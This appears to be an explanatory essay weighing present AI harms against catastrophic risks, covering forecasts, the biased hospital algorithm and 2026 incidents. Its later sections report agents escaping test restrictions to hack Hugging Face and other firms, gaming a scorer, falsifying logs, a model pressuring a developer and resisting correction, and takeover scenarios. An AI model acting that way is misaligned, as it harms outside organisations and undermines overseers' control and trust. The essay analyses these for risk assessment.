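Their judgements differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records, usually trained in methods that reduce bias) tried to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. In the invented example, the ranking of the two problems changed at 1 per cent. The tournament asked about extinction, not 10 million deaths, so its estimates don't apply directly to that example, but a disagreement this large could easily reverse a similar ranking.

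Track records are no help in choosing between published estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Showing with reasonable confidence that she is the worse forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

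Price replies that people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also claims that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader commented that it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

The underlying disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Price places it on whoever wants to set the risk aside, because wrongly dismissing it could be fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on whoever wants the state to limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject. Douglas's two examples suggest that the burden depends on the measure. A government that pays for safety research is like the emergency room, since a false alarm wastes only money. If it forbids companies to release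 their models openly, it is closer to the court, because it imposes a loss on people who may have done nothing dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor accept policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Their objection is strong against drastic restrictions but much weaker against cheap preparation.

In a Noema essay, Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, and three colleagues make a different objection to the arithmetic. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, it outranks every other problem at any probability above zero. They think societies do not and should not reason this way, and point out that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids.

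Price responds to this kind of worry by arguing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those estimates. A better answer is that the case for acting in advance does not depend on infinite losses, as the invented example shows. The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, because scientists can calculate that a large strike is unlikely, and nobody can make that calculation for an AI disaster.

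### Whether people could still intervene

Richards and his colleagues also think there will be time to change course. A superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres until companies had automated mining, shipping, chip factories and power stations, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. It would also have to gain control of weapons of mass destruction before it could use them. At each of these steps, people could see the danger growing and stop. Until the economy was fully automated, they argue, a superintelligence would have reason to keep its suppliers alive. They support some research on extinction but do not think it should be a global priority.

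Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could still intervene once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it and break into military networks. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. Much of this follows from their definition of a superintelligence as better than people at planning and persuasion. Someone who doubts that such a system is possible has little reason to accept their conclusion. Richards and his colleagues propose to counter manipulation the way people counter phishing emails, with training and detection software. That would help against today's scams, but it would work against a superintelligence only if the defenders could keep up with it.

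The earlier checkpoint is the decision whether to build such a system at all. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building an all-powerful doomsday computer. Swoboda and colleagues find this more promising. But developers would have to recognise the danger before they finished the system, and all of them would have to hold back. AI models have already shown abilities that their makers did not predict. When the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to pause in 2023, none did. That is only one episode, and a company might act differently if it found the danger in its own systems.

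Even a clear warning is useful only to people who can respond to it. Someone has to be able to tell that a system has reached a checkpoint, and someone needs the authority to halt it. If Richards and his colleagues are right that there will be warnings, drastic action can wait until they appear, but the work of building those abilities has to start before then.

### How soon advanced AI might arrive

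How much time there is for that work depends on how fast AI advances, and forecasters in 2026 disagreed about this by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters on this question. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system had to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least nine-tenths of the useful tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

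The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

Other forecasters expect it sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033. Their definition differs, since it requires skill at robotics but not the ability to carry out long projects independently. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said five to ten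 years. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

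In August the AI Futures Project described a simple way to estimate that date. Kokotajlo assumed that AI was already doubling the speed of programmers at the leading companies, that the milestone would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. The gain would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which points to spring 2028. If AI were making programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he regards as about the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

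The group changed its forecast dates again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to an estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The estimate came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All of them now think an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They published quickly and warn that their model may contain errors.

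Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to mark them. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, whereas Lifland and colleagues changed their dates because of an estimate about Anthropic, so both accounts may be accurate about different companies.

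Past forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. The 2026 panel's median expert predicted that by December AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that those who had been too optimistic were mainly the heads of AI companies, and only slightly so. This is a reason to treat 2050 as a late estimate, though people who were too cautious about benchmarks could still be too optimistic about AGI.

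The case for preparing holds even if the earliest forecasts for AGI are wrong. Suppose a safeguard takes 13 years to build. If work starts in 2026, the safeguard is ready in 2039, and on the panel's figures there is about a 20 per cent chance that AGI arrives first. If work starts ten years later because 2050 seems far away, that chance rises to nearly 40 per cent. These figures measure the risk that the safeguard is late, which differs from the risk of catastrophe because AGI might turn out to be harmless and less general systems might be dangerous sooner.

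Very short timelines change which preparations make sense. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a 13-year programme will come too late for the first dangerous systems, and only measures that take months, such as slowing development, would help. If the panel's median is closer to the truth, there is time for basic research and new institutions, and less reason to move money quickly away from work on present harms.

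Bengio and colleagues propose rules that people can support even if they disagree about how soon AI will advance. Governments would write strict requirements in advance, which would take effect automatically when AI systems reach specified capabilities and relax if progress slows. In the meantime, companies would state which safety measures they will take if one of their systems shows a particular dangerous capability. Someone who expects slow progress can accept such a rule more easily than a ban, because it imposes little burden if the capability never appears. But the rules depend on testing for these capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues say current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

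## The case against dividing present from future risks

Some researchers refuse to prioritize either present harms or future catastrophes over the other, because they think the two share many causes and would respond to some of the same remedies. A few add that present harms could themselves build up into a catastrophe. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made an early version of this case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, calling it a mistake to see immediate problems such as privacy and bias as disconnected from the less certain risks of superhuman AI.

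### What is wrong with the labels

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to the terms "near-term" and "long-term". Discrimination by software will persist for the foreseeable future, so it is not a short-term problem, and like Häggström they doubt that loss of control over AI is distant. They also think the terms are unfair, because "near-term" can make someone sound short-sighted and "long-term" can make someone sound wise.

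Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest plotting research on a chart instead, with one axis for how advanced the AI systems are and the other for how far ahead their effects lie. Some questions, such as how today's data-intensive applications will change what people expect to keep private, fall in a corner that neither label covers. Prunkl and Whittlestone do most of their work in that corner, mainly because others have neglected it.

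Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, call the split into two camps "arbitrary and unnecessary". They compare AI with a chemical company that has to prevent spills now and also prepare for a future in which its carbon-heavy business may not survive. Competent executives would plan for both, placing each risk on a matrix of likelihood and impact and responding in proportion. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate bias as extremely likely but lower in impact, and extinction caused by runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact.

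Better labels would remove some misunderstandings, but Bristow and colleagues think people would still disagree about how likely an uncontrollable AI system is and about whose interests should come first.

### Two routes to catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the Carnegie Mellon University philosopher Kasirzadeh makes the strongest claim of a connection between present and future risks. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe from an accumulative one.

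A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a thought experiment about a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken institutions over years until a shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. A society with stronger institutions might have survived the same shock. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

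She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and people censor themselves and distrust the authorities. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made financial markets unstable.

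Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already fragile markets, and people riot. Governments try to restore order, but years of disinformation have left the public divided and suspicious. Faults in other AI systems, which had caused little trouble before, now disrupt hospitals and communications. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The blackouts do so much damage because the earlier harms have removed the usual means of recovery, such as public trust and stable markets.

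Kasirzadeh presents this scenario as a thought experiment and doesn't estimate its probability. Five independent conditions that each had a 50 per cent chance of occurring would all occur together only about 3 per cent of the time. She argues that the conditions in her scenario are not independent, because disinformation makes unrest more likely and unrest makes markets less stable. But nobody has measured how strong these links are, and she doesn't specify how much accumulated harm would be critical. The scenario also depends on much more automation than exists today, so it isn't simply a continuation of present harms.

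To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence for a permanent collapse, because countries also shared research and vaccines, and most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her view, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe without threatening humanity's existence. That version is easier to defend and would still be a reason to worry about how present harms combine.

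### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that such AI could be a risk factor. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it doesn't cause one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity could survive but which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

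AI that already exists, or that developers clearly know how to build, could contribute to dangers that have little to do with superintelligence. Competition over AI could increase tension between nuclear states. Social media algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines could weaken the response to the next pandemic, because quarantines and vaccination depend on public trust. The same algorithms could make it harder to agree on climate policy. A race between companies could also lead them to neglect safety, and if they were still neglecting it when somebody built AGI, the results could be catastrophic. By contrast, AI has hardly any effect on the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes.

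Even a small effect can matter if the original danger is large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war over the next 20 years is 5 per cent, and that rivalry over AI increases it by a tenth, to 5.5 per cent. If such a war would kill a billion people, the extra half a percentage point amounts to 5 million expected deaths.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no such estimates, and they deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. AI can help detect cyberattacks, for example, so on balance it could either raise or lower the risk of war. Political division also has many causes, and reforming recommendation algorithms may be a poor way to prevent a nuclear war even if those algorithms contribute to the danger.

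### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The idea of a shared cause is easier to examine in a real system. American hospitals and insurers use software to select patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used example with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

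The developers wanted the algorithm to find people with complex health needs. Illness is hard to sum up in one number, but insurance claims record costs precisely, so they trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs, which it did well. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

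The difference arose because the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, by an average of $1,801 per year. As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, even though the algorithm did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport problems, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices.

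The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Both figures are shares of the selected group, not the proportion of Black patients who would get help.

No working algorithm is likely to reach 46.5 per cent, because the simulation uses illnesses that the patients turned out to have. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions.

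Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. With this version, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same scores was 84 per cent lower.

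### What carries over to more capable systems

The hospital algorithm predicted cost as a stand-in for what people wanted. Bengio and colleagues fear that autonomous AI will also optimise a stand-in. The hospital case shows that a system can do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still fail the people it is meant to help. Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted cost would not have revealed the problem, and adding a human decision-maker was not a reliable safeguard either.

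Unlike the hospital algorithm, which only estimated a number, social media algorithms influence the behaviour by which companies measure their success. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how companies train these algorithms to maximise the time people spend on a site, which promotes content that makes people angry. Such a system may also make its users easier to predict by changing their preferences. A more capable system might tamper with the measurement directly.

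The remedy is harder to apply to advanced systems. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the scores against an independent measure of illness, using diagnoses and blood tests. Once the developers knew the target was wrong, they could change it, and the algorithm had no way to resist. If an advanced system produces research that no person can fully check, there may be no comparable independent measure. If the system can also plan, it might behave well during testing to avoid being retrained. The hospital study is good evidence that developers choose flawed targets, but it provides no evidence on whether a capable system would resist correction.

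The study also counts against the view that present harms are social and future risks are technical, a contrast that Bristow and colleagues find in the stereotypes of the two camps. Unequal care made cost a bad measure of illness, and the technical choice to predict cost carried that inequality into the selection of patients. Predicting illness instead improves the selection but leaves the care unequal.

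### Shared remedies and finite budgets

Commercial pressure contributes to both kinds of risk. Bristow and colleagues say that both camps want to address competition between companies and the lack of accountability. Seth Baum argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2016) that both camps would struggle as long as the field built AI for its own sake.

Audits are a shared remedy for present and future risks. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer says he hopes manufacturers will carry out basic audits before their products reach patients. A law that let auditors inspect training data and company records could help with both hospital software and frontier models. The tests would still differ, because comparing scores between Black and White patients cannot show whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon.

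Incident reporting could also help with both present and future risks. If developers had to report serious failures to one body, investigators might notice the same fault in a medical algorithm and an autonomous agent. This is especially important because, as Kasirzadeh argues, harms can reinforce each other across areas that separate regulators oversee. But people can only report what they notice, and no patient at the hospital could have seen the bias from her own score. A reporting system would probably have missed it until researchers examined the data. A report would also come too late after an irreversible catastrophe.

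Liability compensates victims and, as Sætra and Danaher point out, deters risky behaviour. It works best for moderate harms. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, whether it causes that much damage or 100 times as much. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

Kasirzadeh herself recommends different institutions for the two kinds of catastrophe. For the decisive kind, she wants central control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation. For the accumulative kind, she wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, as financial regulators do to watch for risks to the whole banking system. She thinks governments can combine the two approaches, but governments would have to pay for both.

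Suppose an agency has 30 staff and needs ten to run an incident register that helps with both kinds of risk. It still has to divide the other 20 between hospital software, which requires statisticians, and weapons misuse, which requires biologists and security specialists. The more staff the shared work occupies, the less there is to argue about. Hoes and Gilardi's evidence that people can worry about both kinds of risk does not help the agency decide how to divide the rest.

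Sætra and Danaher think their matrix could help the two sides negotiate. The sides might agree, for example, to acknowledge the risk of extinction but tolerate it for now. To do so, they would have to agree at least roughly on how likely extinction is, and they don't. Sætra and Danaher also accept that some critics would refuse to take part because they see the choice of which risks to score as political.

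If Kasirzadeh is right, the matrix is also flawed because it places each risk separately, when the impact of bias or disinformation would depend on what else was going wrong at the time. Her accumulative argument has a weakness too. Almost any harm weakens institutions a little, so an agency could use the argument to justify whatever it already wanted to do. She proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact, which might eventually show which ones most increase the chance of a collapse.

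## Which feared risks had appeared by late 2026

Arguments that AI could cause human extinction depend on three phenomena, according to El Louadi (2025) in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. These are AI systems that keep improving themselves without human help, AI systems with strategic awareness of their own, and lethal misalignment that developers cannot correct. El Louadi claimed that nobody had observed any of them. The paper is dated 30 November 2025, and the evidence from the year since then includes break-ins at real organisations by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

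El Louadi contrasts these "speculative" risks with "observable" ones such as job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He doesn't hold both lists to the same standard, because his evidence on job losses is itself a forecast that more than 300 million jobs are at risk. He also sees diminishing returns in the yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains had to shrink as scores neared the maximum of 100 per cent. His main claim doesn't depend on either figure.

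### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running as agents, could exploit software flaws. It used weaker safeguards than it applies to public products, but intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents bypassed both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it.

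OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records over six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These numbers are estimates because the investigators studied about one week of activity and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable.

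The test's makers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Instead of giving up, agents looked for ways to cheat. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents were looking for reference solutions and other test materials. Either way, the attack was pointless. Most of the agents already had answers that would have passed, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the extra check they were trying to defeat.

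The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. The company later said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, though agents also gained full control of one of its research clusters.

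OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed such messages, as well as forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant it was, and testing resumed. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

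This seems to weaken El Louadi's claim about strategic awareness. The agents divided up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might help the group. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small trials. However, Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and they often got in one another's way. The agents acted strategically to get a test score, and the investigators found no long-term plan against anyone.

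### Break-ins at other organisations

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed at the time. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

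Anthropic's models were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, and had not broken out of anything. Their instructions described a fictional exercise. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no sign that the models were trying to cheat. Meta and Google later confirmed similar break-ins during Irregular's tests. Google's model had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after a newspaper asked about it.

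On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a public Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public files but no patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, 14 weeks later, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

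Nobody has a reliable total of these incidents. *AI agents are going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models. Some of the effects were small, such as the nearly 30 edits that agents made to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki to leave links for one another (Fortune, 2026). In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents but had made only 27 public. No court has tested that claim, and the 80 occasions were not necessarily successful attacks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put the number of security incidents under investigation at leading AI companies in the tens of thousands. These figures count different things, so they cannot be added together or compared.

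The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. The figures come from Cross (2026), *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, a short article on a trade news site. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet, switched off their cyber safeguards and not told them to stay offline. The institute's researchers were unsure when the agents had recognised that their actions were real. We therefore can't use the 8 per cent figure to estimate how often a product in ordinary use would do the same.

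Some critics blame all of this on the companies' poor security. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out that people built the faulty test environments and deliberately relaxed the safeguards. Poor security explains well how models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the internet. It explains less about OpenAI's agents, which got around restrictions, and it does not explain why models kept going once they were online.

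In a test by the UK institute that summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic later found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. The model came closer to resisting correction than the hospital algorithm that favoured White patients, which could not resist it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions, and if that is true, developers can correct the problem. El Louadi also wrote that rates of catastrophic failure in alignment were falling by orders of magnitude every year. However, OpenAI found that one kind of misbehaviour, unauthorised communication between agents, increased during one of its training runs.

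### What AI can do in a cyberattack

All of those break-ins came from companies' or researchers' own training and tests, but criminals and other attackers were using AI too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*. Many exploited familiar weaknesses, but the attackers worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently. An AI-powered hack put some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a report that an AI agent logged into a system, found a weakness and used it to reach personal data. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to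 Spanish Regulator*, calls it the first such case reported there.

In early December, the AI company Perplexity said it had blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to steal its cloud credentials. Related attacks reportedly succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). How much AI contributed to such an attack is usually hard to tell, because a skilled person might have done the same thing more slowly. South Korea's financial regulator counted 40 hacking incidents in five weeks, but nobody has shown that all of them were AI attacks.

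The UK institute's controlled tests show more clearly what the models can do without help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. It expected this network to withstand every model released in 2026. On 1 December, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

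Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution about the result. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and there were no human defenders. One important Windows protection was switched off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is true of few real organisations. The NCSC warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results.

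Both views are reasonable. The test does not measure how likely a hospital or a bank is to be hacked, but the comparison between models is hard to dismiss. All three attacked the same network with the same flaws, and only the newer two got in.

OpenAI had reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. In August it delayed the model's release out of concern that hackers could use it to outpace human defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level on its own scale and one that none of its earlier models had reached. Because OpenAI graded its own model, the institute's result is useful outside evidence that the grade was not just advertising.

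### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner and partly out of date. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, which would be four people and five people if the groups were about equal in size.

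This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. With so few successes, the trial would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the success rate. No comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by early October.

Anthropic's assessment in June 2026 was less comforting. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, which tested beginners rather than groups that already have money and expertise. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and such groups are much harder to recruit for a trial than 153 novices.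 There is no public record of a biological attack that AI made possible.

### AI that speeds up AI research

El Louadi's strongest evidence was about self-improvement. He argued that people had designed every major advance in AI between 2023 and 2025, and that self-improvement experiments levelled off after a cycle or two. In the feared process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI models would build their own successors without people. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* warns that progress might then become too fast for anyone to follow. The Center campaigns on this danger, but it too says that companies are using AI for specific tasks and only aim to remove people from the process altogether.

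Anthropic and OpenAI have reported progress in automating AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

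The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes up 30 per cent of a project's time and AI reduces this to nothing, the project still takes 70 per cent as long as before, so it finishes only about 1.4 times as fast. Running experiments and deciding which questions to ask may still take as long as before.

There is also direct evidence of limits to what AI agents can do. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. These cases suggest that judgement was a bigger obstacle than programming, though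 two is a very small sample and newer models may do better.

El Louadi is still right under the strict definition, because no company has shown an AI system producing its successor unaided. His supporting argument is weaker now, because Anthropic says AI leads some of the research work he described as entirely human.

### Damage, capability and absence

The feared risks fall into three groups according to the public evidence at the start of December 2026.

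| Group | Feared risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real damage | Agents acting without authorisation | Stolen credentials, access to private data, altered websites |
| Real damage | AI-assisted attacks by criminals and others | Government services out of action, credentials taken |
| Capability or tests only | AI breaking into a well-defended network alone | Simulated network with no human defenders |
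| Capability or tests only | Help for well-resourced makers of biological weapons | A developer's assessment of its own model |
| Capability or tests only | AI doing much of AI research | Companies' own measures, with people still supervising |
| Not seen | AI building its successors without people | None |
| Not seen | A biological attack that AI made possible | None |
| Not seen | A lasting loss of control, or mass deaths | None |

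The Hugging Face break-in belongs in the first group even though it began in a test, because the company and its systems were real. It is also a precursor, an event that would probably have to happen before a larger disaster. In July, agents escaped their restrictions and obtained credentials, which would be early steps in the loss of control that worries Bengio and colleagues. Hugging Face then detected the intrusion, and OpenAI stopped the runs.

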